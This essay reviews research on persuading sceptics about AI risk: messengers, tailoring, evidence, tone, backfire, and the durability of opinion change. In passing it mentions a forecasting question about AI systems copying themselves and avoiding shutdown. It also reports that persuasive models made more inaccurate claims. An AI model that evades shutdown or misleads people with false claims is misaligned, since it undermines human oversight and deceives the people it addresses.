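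In Rethink Priorities' surveys, women were more likely than men to expect harm from AI and more supportive of regulation and a pause. This gives little support to some campaigners' suspicion that warnings about AI are less effective because so many of the people who give them are white men who work in technology. But women might have been even more worried if they had heard the warnings from other women. Brodeur's experiment on AI's energy use varied whether the speaker was a scientist or a journalist, with little effect, but most readers probably don't see either as an opponent.

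Campaigners often change the messenger and the argument together. A Republican farmer who warns about AI in a video will probably talk about his family and his town as well. If the video works, the campaign can't tell whether an actor reading the same words would have done just as well.

### Tailoring the message to the reader

Language models can write a different message for every reader at almost no cost, so campaigners no longer have to choose a single version. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested whether this helps with people who disagree. They ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on education with 1,819. In both, GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing opinion, in one of four ways:

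- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to information the person had given at the start of the survey
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it asked questions and helped people find their own reasons to change

The first three messages changed attitudes by similar amounts. The interview was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no significant effect on attitudes. Argyle and colleagues had expected the messages to be increasingly effective, from the generic message to the interview. The messages that worked shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

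The experiments by Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect a difference between the methods only if it was at least about 1.5 or 2 points, which is around half of the whole effect. If tailoring made a message a fifth more persuasive, they would probably have missed it.

The British experiments were large enough to detect much smaller differences. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models information about each person, in some cases including age, party and political ideology. Without this information, the persuasive effect was 8.5 percentage points. Adding it raised the effect by 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), or about 5%. That might be worthwhile for a campaign that reaches millions of people, but a writer with limited time would do better to work on the argument.

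These results may understate the value of responding to what a reader thinks. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model information that included each person's own explanation of their opinion. But people in the comparison group could also state their objections during the conversation, and the model could answer them. The writer of a newspaper article can't respond to readers this way, so they have to find out beforehand which objections are common.

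### Supplying more evidence

The most persuasive of the eight instructions in the British experiments was to provide facts and evidence. It changed opinions by 10.60 percentage points, 27% more than the 8.34 points for the instruction simply to be persuasive. The researchers also counted the checkable factual claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Instructions that led to more claims tended to be more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with a further change of about 0.3 points.

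That figure does not mean that each extra fact adds 0.3 points, because Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the instructions, not the number of claims. A model that gives more facts may also choose better arguments or sound more confident. Participants seemed willing to listen. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but their conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

The most persuasive models were also less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o followed the instruction to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive models, instructions and training methods would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% under average conditions. An AI system did the fact-checking, but its ratings agreed well with those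 of professional fact-checkers on a sample of the claims.

The errors themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. So a writer warning about AI can add facts without adding mistakes. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft the warning has to check every claim, because a sceptical reader who finds one false statement has good reason to distrust the rest.

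In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed ingredients one at a time from conversations in which an AI model argued against a conspiracy theory that the participant believed. This is a different test from adding facts to a message. The subject is also very different, because good evidence contradicts most of those theories, while informed people disagree about whether AI could cause extinction. The experiment is useful here as evidence about the ingredients of an argument, but the size of its effects is a poor guide to what a warning about AI would achieve.

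In the first study, 1,290 Americans rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows the main versions.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard, with evidence and argument | 10.9 |
| Told to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| Told to keep its answers short | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
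| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts was clearly weaker than the standard one. The model used stories, analogies and appeals to empathy instead, but these did not make up for the missing evidence. The instruction removed several things at once, including specific facts, sources and logical argument, so the study can't show which of these mattered most.

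The version with short answers suggests that more facts may not always be better. It contained about 18 factual claims per conversation, compared with 26 in the standard version. If each claim added 0.3 points, as in the British experiments, the short version's effect should have been about 2.6 points smaller than the standard version's. Instead, its estimated effect was 2.7 points larger, and the 95% interval for the difference (−1.5 to 6.9) just excludes a 2.6-point reduction. The two projects differ in subject and method, so the comparison is rough, but Costello and colleagues also suspect that choosing the right evidence matters more than the amount.

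The right evidence about AI risk is probably whatever addresses the reader's own doubt. Someone who thinks AI will always obey its makers needs to hear about a system that didn't. Five more quotations from worried scientists would add facts to the article without addressing that doubt.

A second study, with 903 people, tested whether the model could persuade people without a conversation. A single message about the participant's own belief had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation (95% interval 58% to 101%). In the British experiments, a 200-word message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. A written article can't reply to the reader, but it keeps most of the persuasive power of a conversation.

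### Whether the tone has to be friendly

Costello and colleagues found no sign that people had to see a conversation as friendly for it to lower their belief, although advice on talking to opponents usually recommends warmth to avoid the reactance that a hostile tone causes. The version presented as a debate lowered belief about as much as the standard version. When the model was told only to inform people, it did far less to build rapport, again with no detectable loss of effect.

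Tone may still matter, for two reasons. First, the comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect. For the debate version, the 95% interval includes a loss of up to 3.6 points, a third of the standard effect. Second, the researchers told participants that they were in a debate but did not make the model rude, so the study did not test what happens when a writer calls sceptics naive or corrupt.

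People who were told that the AI would try to change their minds still lowered their belief by 9.1 points. This was an estimated 1.8 points less than with the standard version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Campaigners who write about AI risk therefore probably gain little by hiding that they want a law, and they may lose a lot of trust if readers find out later.

Across three experiments on conspiracy beliefs in which the source was an AI, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more. But even those with fairly low trust (one standard deviation below average) lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than people who had discussed an unrelated topic. Good evidence may partly make up for low trust in the messenger, at least once people have agreed to listen.

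### Expert sceptics

Some of the most influential sceptics are AI researchers. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers it effectively zero. Field found that the experts who knew least about AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. This may be because experts who find the whole idea silly have little reason to read about it, so the finding doesn't show that reading more would make them worry more.

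In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns tested what machine-learning researchers might be willing to read about AI safety. They sent eight introductory texts and talks to randomly chosen authors from three leading conferences in the field. The 28 people who took part rated how much they liked each item, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

Participants preferred technical material by and for machine-learning researchers. Their favourite was *More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts in which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argues that AI systems can change in kind as they grow. Their two least favourite were an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard and, in last place, a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI. Both were popular among people who already worried about AI risk. In their comments,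 participants said they disliked philosophical arguments, speculation and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. They wanted empirical evidence and the views of AI researchers.

The ranking does not show which text was most persuasive, because Gates and Burns did not ask whether anyone had changed their mind. A commenter on *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, a post about the study, pointed out that Steinhardt's series barely mentions alignment and makes no explicit claim about existential risk. Researchers may have liked it because it left out the part they disagree with.

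Others in the discussion thought a text like that could still be a good start, because a researcher who accepts it may be more open to a warning months later. Some campaigners have the same hope for messages about jobs and children. In neither case did anyone follow the participants to see whether they became more open to a warning.

The authors' reputations may also have affected the ratings. Researchers might call an argument insightful when it comes from a respected colleague and speculative when it comes from a philosopher. A commenter suggested swapping the names on the texts, which would test this directly, but the study did not do so. Gates's talk came second, and participants probably knew Gates was running the survey.

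Only 28 people rated each text, so differences between neighbouring places in the ranking mean little. The broad preference for technical evidence is more believable because it appears in both the ratings and the comments. It also fits what Hackenburg and colleagues found among the British public. Writers in 2022 had few real incidents to offer researchers who asked for evidence, but in late 2026 they can cite METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

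### How often messages backfire

A message backfires if it moves people away from the view it supports. The idea became popular after Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010 that a correction about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction made conservatives more likely to believe that Iraq had them. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections on 52 topics with more than 10,000 people and found no backfire on any. In 2020 Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock published three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. They found no evidence that information against people's views strengthened those views.

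The newer studies found similar results. Argyle and colleagues gave participants in all four treatment groups arguments against their own position, and on average people moved towards those arguments. In the British experiments, people who disagreed at the start moved by 15.2 points under average conditions, compared with 9.4 points for all participants. Opponents had further to move on the scale, so this doesn't mean that they were more open-minded, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that arguing with opponents strengthens their opposition.

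Messages do backfire in some settings. In *Forced to Face the Truth*, Frohly, Galbiati and colleagues analysed more than 400 studies of moral reminders, which are messages that prompt people to behave well, for example by being honest or generous. The reminders worked on average, with an effect of 0.24 SD, but 12% of the studies found a statistically significant backfire. If reminders had no effect, chance would produce such a result in only about 2.5% of studies. Because these reminders concern people's own behaviour, they are more like an article that tells readers it is wrong to use AI than one that offers evidence about its dangers.

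Backfire among political opponents therefore seems uncommon, at least when researchers measure average opinions shortly after a message. Some individuals may still become more opposed. Hostile readers can also close the page or mock the article online, which these experiments rarely record. In the immigration experiment by Argyle and colleagues, people's views became more moderate, but they did not become more willing to see their opponents as reasonable. Similarly, a reader might come to support testing AI systems and still dislike the people who campaign for it.

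### Which tactics have the best support

The table ranks the tactics by how strong the evidence is that they help with sceptical readers, strongest first. None of the rankings is based on a large randomised test using warnings about AI risk.

| Tactic | Main evidence | Evidence on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying relevant evidence | Removing facts and reasoning cut the effect by about two-thirds (Costello and colleagues), and asking for facts raised it by 27% (Hackenburg and colleagues) | A real incident seemed to help in the Engagious dial tests, but other things changed too |
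| Answering objections | A small average gain over one-sided messages in O'Keefe's analysis | The August script in the same dial tests, again not in isolation |
| Tailoring to the reader | A reliable gain of about 5% (Hackenburg and colleagues), too small for Argyle and colleagues to detect | Little direct evidence |
| Changing the messenger | More openness to opposing arguments (Walsh) | Scientists and journalists did about equally well in Brodeur's experiment |
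| Moral reframing | Good early results (*From Gulf to Bridge*), but worse than a simple instruction in the British experiments | No detectable gain among conservatives, in messages that favoured AI (Castelo and Ward) |

Tailoring ranks above changing the messenger because its benefit, though tiny, is better established. But the right messenger could matter far more for some readers. A conservative who would never open an article by the head of an AI company might read one by his sheriff or pastor. The experiments on evidence can't measure that advantage because everyone in them had already agreed to take part.

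## Longer reading, discussion and lasting change

Most experiments on AI-risk messages ask people for their opinion right after a few minutes of reading. A talk, a book or weeks of debate might change more minds, and for longer. Evidence on longer exposure comes mainly from two unusual groups: an audience that chose to hear a prominent pessimist, and a panel of people picked because they disagreed with each other.

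### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a talk at Harvard University. He argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had collected beforehand. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

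In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report attendees' answers to the same anonymous survey before and after the event. Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 could be matched across both surveys.

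Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. This makes the change look bigger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median could only move from one range's midpoint to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 chose a higher range and 6 chose a lower one.

People who already knew the subject well changed least. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

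| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The correlation between familiarity and the change in people's estimates was −0.38. The obvious explanation is that an argument has the most effect the first time someone hears it. The fall in the experts' estimates is weak evidence because it comes from two people.

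Having less room to move up from a high starting estimate doesn't explain this pattern very well, because the familiarity groups began with similar estimates and people's starting estimates did not significantly predict whether they changed. Lack of room matters more for the survey question about whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 73% already strongly agreed, the highest available answer, and afterwards 85% did.

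Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, which leaves another possible explanation. Someone who had just heard an hour of arguments that were new to her might have decided that she had known only "a little" before. Changing her mind would then have lowered her familiarity rating, rather than low familiarity making her more likely to change her mind. Asking the question at the start would have avoided this problem.

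There was no control group, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the arguments and how much from answering twice or feeling pressure to agree with the speaker. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey. If unimpressed listeners were more likely to skip the second one, the results from people who answered both overstate how persuasive the event was. The audience was also far from typical. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a mean of 16.2% on a similar question, though that question did not assume companies would be unimpeded.

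People's confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and it tended to rise more among those who raised their estimates. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But people swayed by a good speaker would also feel surer, at least that evening. A survey a month later might have helped distinguish a real change in belief from a temporary effect of the talk, but they report none.

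### A few minutes of articles and videos

An earlier study used much shorter material. In 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to raise public awareness of extinction risks, tested news articles and videos. According to its *Paper Summary*, Alexia Georgiadis ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants answered questions before and again after reading or watching one item. The items included a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warnings, a video of Elon Musk, a 500-word Vox explainer and two articles from the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

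Georgiadis asked participants to list the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century. She counted an item as effective for anyone who afterwards added AI to their list or ranked it higher. By this measure, the items raised awareness in 26% to 64% of participants, averaging 40%. Participants also estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century, and the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

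The first measure is weak. Someone who has just watched a clip about AI ending humanity will have AI in mind when asked to list ways humanity could end, even if she thinks that outcome is no more likely than before. The scoring also treated people who moved AI down the list the same as people who hadn't changed. The average probability is a better measure because decreases offset increases, but it still comes from a before-and-after comparison with no control group. Participants came from Prolific, and a reader of the summary warned that its users are unusually liberal and educated.

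Estimates rose by 6.8 points after one article or video in Georgiadis's study and by 6.4 points after an hour-long event at Harvard. The extra time did not appear to help, but many people at Harvard had already heard the arguments. The 15 who had heard only a little were more like Georgiadis's participants, and their estimates rose by 12 points. Fifteen people are too few to show that a longer event works better, and the two studies also asked different questions. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign similar people to an article or a full event.

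### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict future events, has twice given people much longer to persuade each other. In a 2022 tournament, specialists in various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, exchanged arguments for four months, with incentives to share their best ones. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

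Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for AI risk, so the institute ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described it the following year in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 people who were worried about AI, mostly AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the worried group.

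The two groups debated on an online forum for eight weeks, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side. On the calls, they had to summarise each other's views and look for events that would change their minds. The sceptics also read a long series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky and could question specialists from organisations such as DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

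Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered only human extinction and collapses that kept the population below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
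| Worried | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics hardly changed their estimates; their mean fell slightly and their median rose. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of those six said they had become more hopeful because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The small narrowing of the gap was therefore partly a response to the news rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

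Rosenberg and colleagues considered four reasons for the gap. They found moderate evidence against the first, that the groups hadn't engaged with or understood each other. When asked for the other side's best arguments, each group gave a list that mostly matched that side's own account. The lists had at least one omission. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out that the sceptics' summary left out one worried participant's argument that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics had themselves argued that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

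The second possible reason was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030, but this explained little. One of the most useful questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

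Part of the reason is mathematical. A person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

Estimate now = P(event) × estimate if it happens + P(no event) × estimate if it doesn't

Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and thinks some event would raise her estimate to 1%. She can't consistently think the event has more than a 10% chance of happening, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Someone with a very low estimate therefore has to expect most future news to leave it low.

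Longer-term expectations mattered more. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at most economically valuable thinking by 2100 (median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group). But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups were close when forecasting a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a severe outcome, such as the loss of half the population, and the worried group gave 40%.

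Finally, the groups had different ideas about how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is very hard. The worried participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. They were also more willing to rely on a multi-step theoretical argument, while the sceptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

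### Did the sceptics need more exposure?

Lack of exposure is a poor explanation for why the sceptics' estimates were still low after 80 hours. The Harvard results fit with this, since people who already knew a lot about the subject changed little. Exposure may change people's views most when they first meet an argument. After that, their views may depend more on whether they trust long arguments or expect societies to deal with dangers in time.

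But both studies selected people in ways that exaggerate the contrast. The sceptical group included only people who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the earlier tournament. Worried experts had already had four months there to make their case, so anyone they had persuaded was left out. The Harvard audience had chosen to spend an evening listening to an author whose book says everyone will die. Most readers of a news article are somewhere in between, so neither result reliably predicts how much a longer article would change their minds.

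Readers continued the disagreement over long theoretical arguments in the comments on the institute's summary. One thought the worried side had to use them because it was predicting something that had never happened, while sceptics could point to history. Another replied that this didn't make such arguments any more reliable, and thought that failing to persuade clever people with good forecasting records was a strong sign that an argument wasn't good enough.

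In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, so their forecasting records don't settle the matter. The questions covered several subjects as well as AI, and accuracy over three years may be weak evidence of accuracy about 2100.

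*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts each side's case into definitions, facts, causes and moral claims. Sorting claims this way is useful for writers too. For example, two people can agree that AI systems are improving fast but disagree about whether a more capable system would be harder to control, and more graphs of progress won't help resolve that disagreement.

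A real incident is likely to change the risk estimates of sceptics like those in the institute's study more than another essay would. The attack on Hugging Face came three years too late for the study to test this. But a writer who wants support for a policy may not need to change sceptics' estimates at all. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance. They could support independent testing while still thinking the worried group's estimates were a hundred times too high.

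### How much survives after days or weeks

Neither Kestin and Soares nor the Existential Risk Observatory measured whether their effects lasted. The Observatory mentions earlier research in which about half of an effect persisted. If that also held for its own study, and the articles and videos caused the whole rise of 6.8 points, about 3.4 points would remain. This is a guess, because the earlier research covered topics other than AI risk, and those topics vary a lot.

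The effects of opinion articles seem to last longer than those of television adverts. In a field experiment published in 2011, Alan Gerber and colleagues worked with Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign to randomise where and when his television adverts ran. The adverts strongly affected voters' preferences, but most of the effect was gone within about a week. Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby reported in 2018 that the effects of five newspaper opinion pieces shrank over the first days but were still clear a month later.

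Chen and colleagues found that some of the effect of conversations with AI models also remained after five weeks. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. The most durable effect was in a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues, where conversations reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% and the reduction was just as large two months later. Evidence against a specific false claim may have an unusually lasting effect because few people later hear a good counterargument, whereas people who accept a warning about AI will hear many counterarguments.

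Some of the apparent decay may come from an inflated first measurement. Minutes after reading about extinction, people have the subject in mind and may guess what the researcher hopes to hear. Neither is true a month later, so the later figure is probably closer to the lasting change a campaigner cares about.

An effect can also disappear because the control group catches up, which is quite likely in a year like 2026. Suppose a message raises concern by 0.3 points and another AI break-in fills the news the following week. Readers of the message may remain just as worried, but if the news raises everyone else to the same level, the measured effect is zero. The message then made its readers concerned sooner but did not change their eventual level of concern.

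Follow-ups need many participants because the effect is smaller by then and some people have dropped out. If an initial effect of 0.2 SD falls by half, detecting the remaining 0.1 SD takes about 1,570 people per group. If about two-thirds of participants return, as in the study by Chen and colleagues, researchers would have to start with roughly 2,400 per group, compared with about 390 for a study that measures only the immediate effect.

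### When the other side replies

Most of these experiments tested a message without an opposing one, although political messages usually face opposition. Engagious played its groups both an optimistic case for AI and a warning, but reports no later check on which had the more lasting effect.

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman published two experiments in 2010, one of them on the Patriot Act, an American anti-terrorism law. They varied whether people received competing messages together or days or weeks apart. Messages that arrived together tended to cancel each other out. When the messages were spread out, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

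Here is how that could work for AI. Suppose a warning raises support for regulation by 0.3 points and an industry reply lowers it by 0.3. If people read both on the same day, support ends up where it began. If the reply comes three weeks later, when half of the warning's effect has gone, the result is:

Net effect = (0.3 × 0.5) − 0.3 = −0.15

The reply temporarily influences opinion more than the warning does, although it is no stronger a message. Its effect will also fade, so a survey taken the day after either message is a poor guide to lasting opinion.

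In Chong and Druckman's experiments, people who processed the information more deliberately held steadier opinions than the others and gave more weight to what they had read first. This fits the elaboration likelihood model, in which views that people think through last longer. It is also a better argument for long articles than anything in the Harvard survey. A reader who judges each point as she reads may still hold her view when she encounters the reply, even if she has forgotten the details.

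According to The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters, Chong and Druckman concluded that a campaign should start early to shape people's first opinions, communicate often to compete with other messages, and communicate late because effects fade. By autumn 2026, most Americans had already heard both the warnings about AI and the replies, so it was too late to shape their first opinions.

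Conversation can also counter the effect of a frame. In 2003 Druckman and Kjersten Nelson had people read differently framed articles about campaign finance and then discuss the issue. The frame still influenced people who talked only with others who had read the same version, but no longer influenced those whose group had read different versions. A warning about AI might therefore last longer among friends who all follow the same newsletter than in an office where someone has just read the case for developing AI faster.

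A writer can prepare readers for objections. In 1961 William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis attacked common beliefs about health, such as the value of brushing your teeth often. People's beliefs held up better if they had earlier read some objections with answers than if they had read only supporting arguments. McGuire compared this to a vaccine. An article on AI risk could do the same by telling readers they will hear the warnings called marketing, and then citing the investigation by people outside OpenAI into the Hugging Face attack. This may work less well than it did in the study, because people had rarely heard the health beliefs questioned, while many readers have already heard the marketing explanation and half believe it.
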